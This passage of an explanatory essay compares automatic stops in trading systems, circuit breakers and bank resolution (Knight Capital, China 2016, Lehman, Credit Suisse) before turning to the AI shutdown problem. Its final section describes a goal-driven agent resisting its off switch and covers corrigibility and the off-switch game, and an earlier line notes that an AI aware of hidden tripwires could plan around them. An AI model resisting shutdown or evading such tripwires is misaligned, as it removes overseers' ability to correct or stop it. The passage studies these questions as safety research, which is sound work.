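The rate was probably not constant. The faulty trading likely accelerated once the team removed the new code, and a large position costs more per share to unwind than a small one because selling it pushes the price down further. Both suggest that the early minutes cost less than average, so an early stop would have saved more than the table shows.

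Stopping the router would not have fixed the size of Knight's loss at that moment, though. Knight would still have had to sell shares it did not want while their prices moved. In the terms used for reactors and machines, a disconnected router is not in a safe state until someone has dealt with the positions it leaves behind.

Knight later agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the market access rule. By then Knight's parent company had merged with GETCO.

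### Halting a whole market

A stock exchange circuit breaker is a rule that halts trading automatically when prices fall by a set amount. It is meant to give investors time to gather information instead of selling in a panic. US exchanges adopted theirs in 1988, a year after the Dow Jones index of leading shares fell by 22.6 per cent in one day. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), written by exchanges with advice from trading firms, describes how the rule has changed since.

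The current rule uses the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. If the index falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, all share trading stops for 15 minutes. A fall of 13 per cent stops it for another 15 minutes. Each of these halts can happen only once a day, and neither applies from 3:25 pm onwards. A fall of 20 per cent ends trading for the day.

The index reached the 7 per cent level on four days in March 2020, as the Covid-19 pandemic spread.

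| Date | Time of halt | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 | −8.01% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 | −9.58% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 | −12.18% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 | −9.83% | −5.2% |

The exchanges promptly halted more than 9,000 stocks and funds. Futures on the same index trade on a separate exchange, the CME, whose staff halted them by hand after hearing the announcement on a conference call. Investors traded about 4,400 contracts in the roughly one minute this took.

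The working group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm, since prices swung less after trading resumed. But its members came from exchanges and trading firms, and nobody could know how prices would have moved on those four days without a halt.

### China's four days

China introduced a circuit breaker at the start of 2016, after a turbulent fall in share prices the year before. A 5 per cent fall in the CSI 300, an index of shares listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 per cent fall stopped it for the day.

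The index reached both levels on 4 January, the first day of trading. It was down by about 4 per cent for most of the morning, according to a UBS analysis reported by cnyes (2016). CFA Institute's *China's Circuit Breaker* (2016) gives the time it reached 5 per cent as about 13:13, after just over two hours of trading. When trading resumed after the halt, the fall grew from 5 to 7 per cent in about six minutes. The official notice, HKEX's *關於實施指數熔斷的公告* (2016), gives the time of the final halt as 13:33. Those six minutes accounted for 11 per cent of the day's turnover, so investors were trading two to three times as fast as before the halt.

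The regulator defended the rule the next morning, saying that the breaker had helped to cool the market and that investors needed time to get used to it. Science and Technology Daily printed the statement in *证监会发声明回应大股东减持、熔断机制* (2016).

On 7 January the index fell faster. Tang (2016) reports that it was down 5 per cent at about 9:42, and 7 per cent within about two minutes of reopening. Trading ended for the day less than half an hour after it began. The halts came slightly late because the exchanges needed time to calculate the index and process the stop. Some trades went through after each trigger, and the index was down 5.38 and 7.21 per cent when the halts took effect.

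That evening the authorities suspended the breaker. Caixin's *New Stock Market 'Circuit Breakers' Last Just Four Days* (2016) called it the shortest-lived trading rule in the history of China's markets. Reuters' *China Suspends Market Circuit Breaker After Stock Rout* (2016) quotes the regulator's spokesman, who denied that the breaker was the main reason for the slump but accepted that it had done more harm than good.

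UBS pointed to two other reasons for the fall in share prices that week, disappointing economic data and the approaching end of a ban on sales by large shareholders. According to BOFIT's *Chinese stock markets nosedive* (2016), shares in Shanghai were 12 per cent below their end-of-year level on Thursday evening. Kankanews (2016) gives the loss for the whole week as 9.97 per cent, which implies a rise of about 2 per cent on Friday, the first day without the breaker. But on Thursday the regulator had also announced new limits on sales by large shareholders, so the rise does not show that the breaker had caused the fall.

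US exchanges had abandoned very similar thresholds almost two decades earlier. On 27 October 1997 the Dow Jones index fell by 4.5 per cent, which triggered a half-hour halt. Within 24 minutes of trading resuming, the index reached the second threshold, and the market closed for the day with a loss of 7.2 per cent. SEC staff noted that the index had fallen as far as the first threshold on 11 earlier days since 1945, and they found little evidence that trading on 27 October had become difficult enough to justify a halt. The prevailing view afterwards was that the two thresholds were too low and too close together, and might have added to the selling. In 1998 the exchanges replaced them with thresholds of 10, 20 and 30 per cent.

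### The magnet effect

The Chinese regulator cited the "magnet effect" as one reason for suspending the circuit breaker. The effect occurs when investors who expect a halt sell before it comes, because they fear being unable to sell afterwards, and their sales bring the halt closer.

Suppose an investor would lose 3 per cent, on average, if a halt stopped her from trading, while selling now would mean accepting a price 1 per cent lower than she hopes to get later. Selling makes sense if the chance of a halt is more than one in three. If the chance is 20 per cent, she waits. But investors more nervous than she is are already selling, and once their sales raise the chance to 50 per cent, she sells too, which brings the next investor closer to selling. Depositors at a weak bank face a similar choice when they expect it to close.

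*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) uses a mathematical model to compare the same market with and without a circuit breaker, as Vereckey explains in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*. During a halt, shareholders cannot adjust their holdings, however much bad news arrives. They therefore want to own fewer shares when the halt begins, and the price has to fall until somebody is willing to hold the rest. Investors anticipate this drop and start selling earlier. As the market nears the threshold for a halt, prices swing more widely, trading increases, and sharp falls become more likely than sharp rises.

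In an earlier version of the model, Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017) obtained the effect without panic, using investors who trade to share risk. Whether a circuit breaker does harm overall depends on why people trade, according to the paper's 2023 abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are “circuit breakers” overrated?* (2023). A halt is harmful if it stops people from reducing their risk, but it may be useful if it mostly interrupts irrational speculation.

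Chen and colleagues tested the model on S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020. For each moment, they measured how far the market was from the nearest threshold. As the distance shrank, trading increased and volatility rose faster and faster. This fits the model, but the market is close to a threshold only after a large fall, and large falls tend to make prices volatile even where there is no breaker, so it is hard to tell how much of the pattern the breaker caused. *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers* also found that prices of Chinese index futures were more likely to fall when a halt was imminent.

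### Evidence against the effect

The MWCB Working Group found no magnet effect at the American thresholds of 7 and 13 per cent. On 11 March 2020 the S&P 500 fell by as much as 6.07 per cent but did not reach 7. The index fell further after each of the four halts, but it never reached 13 per cent, and on three of the four days it stayed at least three percentage points away. A strong pull towards the thresholds should have made the index reach them more often.

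However, these days are a weak test. On 16 March the index had fallen 7 per cent one second after the market opened, which left investors no time to sell in anticipation of a halt. On 9 and 12 March the fall took less than six minutes, after heavy selling overnight. The index approached the threshold gradually only on 18 March. The first two American halts also last only 15 minutes, whereas investors in China who had not sold before the index fell 7 per cent had to wait until the next day. In the United States, trading stops for the rest of the day only after a 20 per cent fall. The index did not come near that threshold, and the working group drew no conclusion about it.

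Other studies of March 2020 are more favourable to halts, but they mostly concern what happened after trading resumed. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices rose immediately after reopening. But it also found that investors bought more of the stocks that had fallen furthest, and it concludes that the halts helped to stabilise the market. The World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' trade association, has an interest in the answer, but its finding that selling pressure eased and returns steadied after the halts is plausible.

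These results are compatible with a magnet effect, since the prospect of a halt can make investors sell sooner even if the halt itself calms them. Which effect is stronger depends largely on the thresholds and the length of the halt. China's first threshold was low, and a further fall of only two percentage points stopped trading for the rest of the day, so investors had a strong reason to sell quickly and very little time to do it.

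### Speed and judgement

An automatic trigger is fast because people decide in advance when it should act. They have time to think, and nobody has to take responsibility for stopping a profitable business on uncertain evidence. Suppose Knight had connected SMARS to a limit of $200 million, a hundred times the limit on the 33 Account. If the unwanted positions had grown at a constant rate, they would have reached that limit in about 80 seconds, and the firm would have lost about $14 million. A person who had to notice the problem, consult colleagues and decide would have struggled to act that quickly.

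Knight could have afforded false alarms. If such a limit had halted SMARS by mistake every week, and each halt had cost $100,000 (an invented figure), the total for a year would have been $5.2 million, which Knight lost in about half a minute on 1 August.

The trigger measures only how far the market has fallen. A fall of 7 per cent may mean that the market is failing, or that investors are correctly taking account of very bad news. Hui Chen told Vereckey that he saw no obvious signs of dysfunction as the market neared its threshold in March 2020, and that the market would probably have been fine without the halts. A trigger can also fail to halt a market that is malfunctioning. In the "Flash Crash" of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index fell by about 9 per cent and recovered within minutes. Some shares traded for as little as one cent, but the market-wide breaker never operated because its threshold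 was 10 per cent at the time.

A different automatic stop did operate that afternoon, when CME's system paused trading in S&P 500 futures for five seconds because their price was falling unusually fast. The market began to recover at about the same time, but the timing alone does not prove that the pause was the cause. A trigger that reacts to the speed of a fall may be better at detecting a malfunction than one that reacts only to its size, and five seconds is too short for traders to fear being unable to exit their positions.

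Chen recommends that regulators look for more direct evidence of disorderly trading instead of relying on prices alone. This would restore some judgement, but officials would need time to assess the evidence, and investors would find halts harder to predict. If investors were unsure of the threshold, the rush to sell before it was reached might be weaker, or it might start earlier.

A limit on SMARS would have avoided this difficulty. Investors can anticipate a halt because exchanges publish their thresholds, but the router could not anticipate a stop and trade faster to get ahead of it. Developers run Bostrom's tripwires without the AI's knowledge for the same reason, since an AI system that learned where the boundary lay could plan around it as investors do.

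Automatic triggers are therefore safest when the stop is brief and a person decides what happens next. Knight could, at little cost, have required someone to reset SMARS by hand, as the ISO standard does for machines. Keeping a whole stock market closed until officials agree to reopen it would be more dangerous, because investors who did not know how long they would be locked in would have even more reason to sell early. With a fixed halt of 15 minutes, they at least know when they can trade again.

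## Lehman Brothers, AIG and Credit Suisse: closing a bank that others depend on

Regulators close small banks routinely. In the United States, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, finds a buyer in advance, takes over the failed bank and sells it at once, so insured depositors hardly notice. A large bank is much harder to close because other firms hold its debt, trade with it and keep their property in its accounts.

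The American authorities let the investment bank Lehman Brothers fail on 15 September 2008 and rescued the insurer AIG a day later. Governments then spent more than a decade building procedures for closing such firms without causing widespread harm. In March 2023 the Swiss authorities had those procedures ready for Credit Suisse, but arranged a merger instead.

### How Lehman's failure spread

Lehman had $639 billion of assets at the end of May 2008, including tens of billions in property loans and other investments that potential buyers thought it had overvalued. A paper by the FDIC (2011) describes its last days. Lenders withdrew short-term funding and trading partners demanded more collateral. The last potential buyer, the British bank Barclays, dropped out on Sunday 14 September after failing to get immediate approval from its regulators.

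Lehman's staff had drafted a plan to wind the firm down over six months, assuming the Federal Reserve Bank of New York would lend it money in the meantime. The New York Fed refused, and the parent company filed for bankruptcy at 1:30 on Monday morning. In machine-safety terms, Lehman had planned a category 1 stop, an orderly halt before the power goes off, but its bankruptcy was closer to a category 0 stop, where the power is cut immediately.

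Lehman's parent company had 209 subsidiaries in 21 countries, according to *The Failure Resolution of Lehman Brothers*, a New York Fed study by Fleming and Sarkar. The group was also party to more than 900,000 derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on the price of something else, such as oil or a currency.

Bankruptcy normally freezes a firm's debts so that no creditor can take assets ahead of the others, but American law exempts most derivatives from the freeze. Lehman's parent company had guaranteed many of its subsidiaries' derivatives, so its bankruptcy filing counted as a default on those contracts, and the other parties could cancel them. Suppose one subsidiary had agreed to sell oil to an airline at a fixed price, and another had bought oil on an exchange to cover the risk. If the airline cancels, the purchase on the exchange becomes a bet on the oil price. Lehman's American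 brokerage was left with positions like this, which had hedged the energy business of other Lehman companies.

The brokerage stayed open until Friday 19 September while Barclays arranged to buy it. The clearing house that settles American share trades wanted a solvent firm to take on all the brokerage's liabilities, but Barclays refused. The clearing house then reversed the transfers that customers had made out of their accounts that Friday, and customers could not get back $468 million of their property until a court restored it the following February. Administrators took over Lehman's London brokerage on the day the parent failed, and hedge funds that kept securities there waited months or years to get them back.

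Lehman's failure did the most damage through one of its lenders, the Reserve Primary Fund. This was a money market fund, which people use much like a bank account because each share is supposed to be worth exactly a dollar. It had $62 billion, of which $785 million, about 1.3 per cent, was in Lehman's short-term debt. Even if that debt was worthless, the fund had lost little more than a cent in the dollar. But investors who left first would still be paid a full dollar a share, leaving the others to bear the whole loss. Investors asked for about $40 billion back within two days. If all of them had been paid in full, the $785 million loss would have come to 3.6 cents in the dollar for those who stayed. On 16 September the fund priced its shares at 97 cents.

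Over the rest of the week, investors withdrew about $310 billion from American money market funds, 15 per cent of the total, until the Treasury announced a temporary guarantee. Money and Banking's *Financial crisis the endgame* describes how credit dried up even for borrowers with good collateral, while the American economy shrank that autumn at the fastest pace since quarterly records began in 1947. Lehman's collapse was only one cause of the contraction. The government had taken control of the mortgage lenders Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac a week earlier, and the economy would have shrunk to some extent anyway.

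### What the disorder cost

In January 2011 the people running the bankruptcy expected to pay Lehman's senior unsecured creditors 21.4 cents on the dollar and shareholders nothing. Most of the creditors' losses predated the filing, because the assets had been worth less than the books showed. The abrupt filing added to those losses. Fleming and Sarkar cite an estimate by the court's examiner that it destroyed up to $75 billion. Creditors as a whole initially expected to lose about $286 billion, so on these figures the abrupt filing accounted for at most about a quarter of the loss.

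The largest identified loss was on derivatives. Other firms owed Lehman $48 billion on contracts that it could have unwound in an orderly way, and it reportedly lost about $34 billion (70 per cent) of this. This estimate is disputed. On another view, trading partners overstated their claims and the court later cut them back, so the estate lost little on derivatives in the end.

The Federal Reserve did lend to Lehman's American brokerage in the week after its parent filed for bankruptcy, and Fleming and Sarkar consider that money critical to the fairly smooth transfer of most customers' accounts to Barclays. The rest of the shutdown took years. Advisers' fees had passed $1 billion by November 2010, and even after creditors had approved a final plan, GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, expected the international lawsuits to last several more years.

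### AIG, one day later

AIG had sold banks protection against losses on mortgage securities. As the securities fell in value, the banks could demand collateral, and by 16 September AIG was running out of cash. That evening the Federal Reserve agreed to lend it up to $85 billion, and the government took a stake of almost 80 per cent.

Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve, gave the reason in a speech the following April, quoted by Wrightson. He judged that AIG's collapse would create risks at least as great as Lehman's had. It would have left banks around the world without the protection they had paid for, in the same week they were cancelling contracts with Lehman.

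Whether the authorities could have saved Lehman in the same way is still disputed. Bernanke said that the Fed and the Treasury had tried to prevent its failure. Money and Banking reports that the economist Laurence Ball went through the documents and concluded that the Fed could have rescued it. An unnamed Fed official, quoted in PBS's *Six years after Lehman, debating Fed independence and bank insolvency*, called letting Lehman fail "a policy and political decision, not a legal decision". The article also notes that the Treasury found $50 billion for money market funds within days. Calabria (2014), in *Letting Lehman Fail Was A Choice, And It Was The Right One*, agrees that it was a choice and thinks the mistake was rescuing the others.

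Money and Banking's *The Lender of Last Resort and the Lehman Bankruptcy* is more forgiving of the officials, because by September 2008 nobody had the tools to close a firm of Lehman's size and complexity quickly. Officials could let such a firm collapse or pay to keep it running. Within two days, they let Lehman collapse and rescued AIG.

### Why "too big to fail" encourages risk

A government will probably not close an organisation if doing so would cause widespread harm, and everyone who deals with the organisation can work this out in advance. The threat of closure then stops influencing how the organisation behaves. Economists call this moral hazard, where people take more risk because somebody else will bear the loss.

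Most of the discipline on a bank comes from its lenders. Consider a hypothetical bank with $5 of its shareholders' money and $95 of borrowed money, ignoring ordinary interest. It can make safe loans that will be worth $104 in a year, or risky ones that are equally likely to be worth $116 or $84. The risky loans would be worth only $100 on average.

| | Safe loans | Risky loans |
|---|---|---|
| Average value after a year | $104 | $100 |
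| Shareholders' average payout if lenders expect to bear losses | $9 | $5 |
| Shareholders' average payout if lenders expect a rescue | $9 | $10.50 |

Lenders who expect to bear losses will finance the risky loans only if the bank promises to repay $106, since half the time they will recover only $84. Shareholders then get $10 half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of $5, so the bank prefers safe loans. Lenders who expect a rescue ask for only $95, whether the loans are safe or risky. Shareholders then average $10.50 on the risky loans, and the taxpayer pays $11 half the time.

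Wiping out the shareholders in a rescue does not solve the problem, because they would lose everything without a rescue too. As long as the government protects the lenders, the bank can borrow cheaply to take risks it would otherwise avoid. The same may be true of any supplier whose customers have no substitute, possibly including the developer of a widely used AI model.

Lehman's managers appear to have counted on a rescue. In March 2008 the Federal Reserve had helped JPMorgan Chase buy Lehman's smaller rival Bear Stearns, and the FDIC reports a belief at Lehman that the government would do the same again, whatever it said in public. Lehman was still buying back its own shares at the beginning of that year. In August it decided against hiring bankruptcy lawyers, partly because it feared that the news would cause the bank to fail. At the end of August a Korean state bank reportedly suggested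 paying $6.40 a share when the market price was $17.50. Lehman did not accept, though it might have if its board had taken closure seriously.

So the expectation of a rescue made Lehman's failure both more likely and more disorderly. After the damage of that week, a threat to close another bank of its size was even harder to believe. To make such a threat credible again, governments needed a closure method they would be willing to use.

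### How to close a large bank

In November 2011 G20 leaders endorsed an international standard for resolution, regulators' term for managing a bank's failure so that its essential services continue and its investors bear the losses. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), whose members are central banks, regulators and finance ministries, wrote the standard. The FSB's *2023 Bank Failures* (2023) explains the main resolution tools.

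The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires large American banks to write resolution plans, or "living wills". Each plan sets out which legal entity runs which business, what the entities owe each other, which computer systems they share and how the authorities could wind up the bank quickly. If the plan is not credible, regulators can impose stricter requirements and eventually order the bank to sell businesses. Such a plan would have been useful in 2008, when Lehman's American brokerage formally employed much of the group's staff, including some abroad, and owned key computer systems that the group's other companies needed.

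With the next tool, a single point of entry, the authorities take over only one company, usually the holding company at the top, and the subsidiaries that serve customers stay open. Lehman's failure also began at the top, but it spread to the subsidiaries through guarantees and shared funding. For a single point of entry to work, losses must pass from the subsidiaries to the holding company's investors.

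This requires investors who have agreed to bear losses. Since 2015 an FSB standard has required the largest international banks to issue a minimum amount of debt that the authorities can write off or turn into shares, which is called a bail-in. Suppose a bank has $100 of assets, funded by $85 of deposits, $10 of bail-in bonds and $5 of shares, and it loses $8. The loss wipes out the $5 of shares and $3 of the bonds, and the authorities turn the remaining $7 of bonds into new shares. The bank now has $92 of assets against $85 of deposits, and depositors have lost nothing. The bondholders own the bank and may get some of their money back if it recovers.

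While this happens, a stay also prevents trading partners from cancelling derivatives merely because the bank has entered resolution. The stay usually lasts no more than two business days, during which the authorities can move the contracts to a solvent buyer or a temporary "bridge" company. After the move, trading partners can no longer cancel because of the bank's failure. A long stay would defeat its purpose, since nobody would want to trade with a bank that might lock them in for weeks.

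Finally, the services have to keep running, which takes staff, computers, access to payment systems and above all cash. A bank with plenty of capital can still run out of cash if all its depositors withdraw their money. The Dodd-Frank Act therefore lets the FDIC borrow from the Treasury to fund a large firm in resolution. If selling assets does not repay the full loan, other financial firms must pay the rest.

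Together, these tools make closure much more selective. The owners lose their bank and the managers lose their jobs, but customers can still use the cash machines. This is closer to isolation than to shutdown on the ladder of control capabilities.

### Lehman's failure replayed

The FDIC's 2011 paper imagines what would have happened to Lehman if the Dodd-Frank Act had been in force:

1. From March 2008, after Bear Stearns, FDIC staff work inside Lehman, study its living will and value its doubtful assets. In the spring, regulators tell the board that there will be no rescue and set a deadline of July for finding a buyer or new capital.
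2. In August the FDIC invites bids. A bidder may take the whole firm, with a partial guarantee against losses on the worst assets, or leave those assets behind.
3. In early September the parent fails. The FDIC takes it over and transfers the business to the winner, assumed to be Barclays, the same day. Barclays also takes over the parent's guarantees, so trading partners have little reason to cancel their contracts.
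4. The FDIC pays creditors part of their money at once, from the proceeds and from borrowing.

The paper estimates that general creditors would have recovered 97 cents in the dollar. The parent had $210 billion of assets, and buyers doubted the value of $50 billion to $70 billion of them. If these doubtful assets had lost $40 billion, shareholders and junior bondholders would have absorbed the first $35 billion. The other $5 billion would have fallen on creditors who were owed $175 billion, a loss of just under 3 per cent.

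Even if the whole $70 billion of assets had been worthless, the same creditors would still have recovered 80 cents on the dollar. The estimate is more sensitive to the paper's passing assumption that nobody would claim on the parent's guarantees. If such claims had added $100 billion (an invented figure) to the $175 billion, the recovery would have fallen to 62 cents, even with a loss of only $40 billion on the assets. There would be no such claims if Barclays took over the guarantees, so the result depends on finding a buyer, which is a lot to assume in the middle of a financial crisis. Barclays had objected to $52 billion of Lehman's assets and had failed to get British regulators to waive a shareholder vote. The FDIC believes that a loss-sharing deal would have dealt with both problems.

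If no buyer had come forward, the FDIC would have needed a bridge company and a great deal of cash. It can at first borrow the equivalent of up to 10 per cent of the failed firm's assets, which for Lehman would have been about $64 billion, and it can borrow more once it has a repayment plan. Lehman's brokerage alone had relied on $80 billion of one type of short-term secured loan in May 2008, and had $650 million of it left by 19 September. The FDIC also notes that the American ban on cancelling derivatives might not have covered those under English law.

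In the paper, the FDIC assesses how well its own new powers would have worked. Its record with ordinary banks is some evidence for that assessment. Between 1995 and 2007 it prepared to close 150 banks and only 56 failed, which the paper attributes partly to managers looking harder for a buyer once they saw the preparations. But in the crisis years, 2008 to 2010, only a quarter of the banks it prepared to close escaped failure. Some of the banks that survived would have recovered without any threat, and none of the banks was much like Lehman.

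Other critics object more to the law than to the paper. Calabria calls the law's promise of more regulatory tools empty and says the law adds to regulators' bias towards bailouts. In 2017 President Trump ordered a review of the FDIC's powers over large firms, on the ground that access to government money might encourage creditors to take excessive risks. Without that money, a bank in resolution might have to stop making payments within days, and officials would face the same choice as in September 2008.

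American regulators have also found faults in many of the plans. In April 2016 the Federal Reserve and the FDIC jointly rejected the plans of five of the country's eight most important banks, including JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America. In June 2024 they criticised how four banks planned to unwind their derivatives, which had been the most complicated part of Lehman's bankruptcy.

### Credit Suisse had a plan

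Credit Suisse was one of about thirty banks that the FSB classes as important to the global financial system. According to FINMA (2023), the Swiss financial regulator, scandals, management errors and a badly executed strategy had cost it the confidence of clients and investors. In October 2022, after rumours on social media, clients withdrew up to 15 billion Swiss francs a day. The bank survived because it had about 230 billion francs in assets that it could quickly turn into cash.

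FINMA had begun intensive crisis meetings with foreign regulators that summer. Over the following months it valued the bank twice, drafted the legal order for a resolution and shared translations with the authorities in London and Washington. It also cut the notice it would need from up to ten days to five. FINMA had clear authority, a rehearsed procedure and more than half a year, whereas the managers near Piper Alpha had to improvise within minutes and without instructions. Al Arabiya's *Credit Suisse crisis shows lessons to learn, Swiss watchdog says* (2023) reported that FINMA's last review before the rescue had given Credit Suisse full marks for resolution planning.

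The second run began on 15 March 2023. Several American banks had just failed, and the chairman of Credit Suisse's largest shareholder said the shareholder would not invest any more. That night Credit Suisse asked the Swiss National Bank for emergency loans. FINMA had decided to carry out the resolution if no other solution emerged by Sunday 19 March. That Sunday UBS, the other large Swiss bank, agreed to buy Credit Suisse.

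| | The merger | The prepared resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | CHF 3 billion in UBS shares | nothing |
| Holders of AT1 bonds, designed to take losses early (CHF 16 billion) | nothing | nothing |
| Holders of other bail-in bonds | no loss | all bonds converted into shares |
| Emergency lending | up to CHF 250 billion | included a new facility of CHF 100 billion |
| State guarantee against losses on assets | CHF 9 billion, after UBS had borne the first CHF 5 billion | none |
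| The bank afterwards | part of UBS | independent, with new managers |

The government used emergency law to create the new lending facilities and to deny the shareholders of both banks a vote on the merger.

### Why the Swiss authorities chose the merger

The Swiss authorities thought a merger with UBS had the best chance of calming the market. Credit Suisse had lost its clients' trust, and a bail-in would have given it more capital without necessarily restoring that trust. According to *The need for reform after the demise of Credit Suisse* (2023), which the Expert Group on Banking Stability wrote for the Swiss finance ministry, Credit Suisse remained well capitalised until the end. The report contrasts this with the case of UBS, which was rescued in 2008 after heavy losses on American mortgages.

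The Parliamentary Investigation Committee's *Conduct of federal authorities in the context of the Credit Suisse crisis* (2024) casts some doubt on that. In 2017 FINMA had allowed the group's main banking company to value its subsidiaries generously when it calculated its capital. Without this concession, the company's capital ratio would have been 5 per cent in the autumn of 2022, well below the legal minimum. Clients therefore had some reason to distrust the bank's published capital figures.

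The authorities also worried that a bail-in might lead investors to sell the bonds of other banks. It would have imposed losses on the holders of more than 50 billion francs of debt, a week after the American failures. No country had ever bailed in a bank of such importance, and Karin Keller-Sutter, the finance minister, was unwilling to let Switzerland be the first, according to BusinessLIVE's *Switzerland was right to back Credit Suisse rescue plan, report notes* (2023).

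Turning the debt into shares also raised legal doubts. American investors held much of the debt, and the conversion would have counted as a sale of securities under American law. Such a sale has to be registered unless an exemption applies, and the American regulator does not confirm exemptions in advance. Its staff thought a bank would struggle to compile the required financial information over a weekend.

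Finally, part of the Swiss fallback was missing. In 2016 the FSB had recommended that countries set up a public liquidity backstop, a standing promise of government-guaranteed loans to a bank in resolution. Both FINMA and the National Bank wanted one by 2018 at the latest. The government agreed on the outline of a bill only in spring 2022, so in March 2023 it had to create the backstop by decree. Officials could do this quickly because they had already worked out the details, but Credit Suisse's clients had not known the backstop would exist.

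### Would resolution have worked?

The FSB concluded that the Swiss authorities could have carried out the resolution plan for Credit Suisse. The bank would have reopened on Monday 20 March with core capital equal to about 44 per cent of its risk-weighted assets, a very high figure. No ordinary savers were known to hold the bonds. The foreign regulators had confirmed that they were ready, and the review found no remaining material obstacle.

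The FSB's interviews are more informative about the danger of a wider panic than its own opinion. Thirteen large international investors said that the market had mostly expected a resolution in which bondholders lost money. They saw Credit Suisse as a special case whose troubles came from its own business. Similarly, most of the foreign officials and private institutions interviewed by the Expert Group thought the risk of a global crisis was considerably smaller than the Swiss National Bank and the finance ministry did. However, all of them spoke after the market had calmed down, and investors describing in July what they expected in March may remember being calmer than they were.

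The FSB had also written the standard it was judging, so it had a strong incentive to find it sound. The Expert Group was less sure, and left open whether the plan could have worked or whether the authorities had judged it unrealistic or too risky.

The 44 per cent does not settle whether the resolution would have worked either, because it measures capital, and Credit Suisse was failing for lack of cash and confidence. If clients had kept leaving at the pace of October 2022, even the new 100 billion francs would have lasted about a week. The resolution would have succeeded only if its announcement had persuaded most of them to stay. The takeover by UBS did persuade them, since they could see that a stronger bank now stood behind their money. It would have been harder to convince clients on Monday morning that an independent Credit Suisse under new managers was safe, because they already distrusted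 the bank.

Still, the prepared resolution probably helped bring about the merger. Credit Suisse's board knew that shareholders would get nothing if the talks failed, which gave it a reason to accept 3 billion francs. The officials also knew they could act without UBS. The FDIC had hoped to put Lehman's board in the same position as Credit Suisse's. A closure plan can have this effect only if the bank believes the authorities will carry it out.

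### After the merger

The merger cost taxpayers nothing. Credit Suisse had repaid the state-backed loans by the end of May 2023, UBS gave up the loss guarantee in August, and the government had earned about 200 million francs in fees on its guarantees. This outcome was not certain in March, and the Expert Group judged that summer that the chance of a loss on the guarantee had not been negligible. The parliamentary committee credited the authorities with preventing a global financial crisis and found that their use of emergency law was legal, according to The Swiss Times' *Parliamentary committee calls for lessons to be learned from emergency merger* (2024).

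Less visibly, the merger also weakened the threat of closure. Investors had lent Credit Suisse tens of billions of francs on the understanding that they would lose the money if the bank failed. When it did fail, only the AT1 holders among them lost anything. Shareholders, who should have taken losses first, did better than the AT1 holders. Anyone buying bail-in bonds from a large bank can now hope to be spared by another merger, and in the example of the invented bank above, that hope is enough to make risky lending attractive again.

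UBS is now too large for another Swiss bank to take over. This could make resolution more credible, because the government no longer has that easier option. But Switzerland also depends on UBS more than it did on either bank separately, so a government that would not risk resolution with Credit Suisse has even more reason to hesitate with UBS.

The American banks that failed that month were smaller and exposed a different weakness. Depositors took more than $40 billion out of Silicon Valley Bank on 9 March 2023 and had asked to withdraw another $100 billion. The FDIC normally starts preparing a closure 90 to 100 days ahead, but it had little planning information for this bank, which had only recently grown large enough to need a resolution plan. The authorities closed the bank and wiped out its shareholders but protected all depositors, including those above the insurance limit, because they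 feared that customers of similar banks would rush to withdraw their money. Depositors at a bank of that size now have less reason to ask how it invests their money.

In Switzerland, FINMA asked for the power to impose fines and for stricter capital rules, Swissinfo reported in December 2023. A year later, the bill for a permanent liquidity backstop was still before parliament. The Parliamentary Investigation Committee blamed the delay on the government's reluctance. It noted that since about 2015 the government had made concessions to the large banks to keep them competitive, against the advice of FINMA and the National Bank.

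In June 2025 the government proposed that UBS should back its foreign subsidiaries entirely with its own core capital, and estimated that the bank would need about $26 billion more. It argued that this would also make the subsidiaries easier to sell in a crisis, because selling one at a loss would no longer reduce the capital that protects the Swiss parent. UBS objected that the requirement was disproportionate and would put it at a disadvantage to foreign rivals. Much the same argument had led to softer rules before Credit Suisse failed.

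## A formal model of an agent with an off switch, and tests on real models

Unlike Knight's order router, an AI agent might have a reason to avoid being disconnected. If it chooses actions by how well they serve a goal, it will usually rate its own shutdown as a loss, because it can do nothing more towards the goal once it is off. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee, which it cannot do if it is "dead". Even without a fear of death, the robot could resist shutdown because it predicts that no coffee will arrive if someone presses its off switch.

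Researchers call an agent corrigible if it accepts correction. "Corrigibility", a 2015 paper by Nate Soares and colleagues, set out four conditions for this, which Thorstad (2026) lists in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. A corrigible agent tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not manipulate or deceive them, tends to repair safety measures that break, and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it develops. Soares and colleagues tried to make an agent corrigible by adjusting its goal, but at best they could make it indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off.

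### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, proposed making the agent unsure of what people want. Their model has one robot and one human. The robot is considering an action that is worth U to the human, and its aim is to do whatever is best for the human. The human knows U but the robot has only probabilities for it. The robot moves first and has three choices:

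1. It acts at once and bypasses the human, which is worth U.
2. It switches itself off, which is worth 0.
3. It proposes the action and waits. The human either lets it proceed, which is worth U, or switches it off, which is worth 0.

E[ ] denotes an average over the possible values of U, weighted by the robot's probabilities. Acting is worth E[U], and switching off is worth 0. A rational human allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)]. Since max(U, 0) is never less than U or 0, waiting is worth at least as much as acting or switching off. It is worth strictly more than both if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

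Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. Acting is worth 9 − 2 = 7 on average. Waiting is worth 9, because the human prevents the bad outcome. The robot therefore leaves its switch alone without being programmed to obey, even though it is 90 per cent sure the action is good.

This works only because the human's decision carries information about U. If a waiting robot were switched off at random half the time, waiting would be worth half of 7, and the robot would do better to act. The model also assumes that the robot loses nothing by waiting. In the example, a robot that lost more than 2 by waiting would not wait.

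### An overseer who makes mistakes

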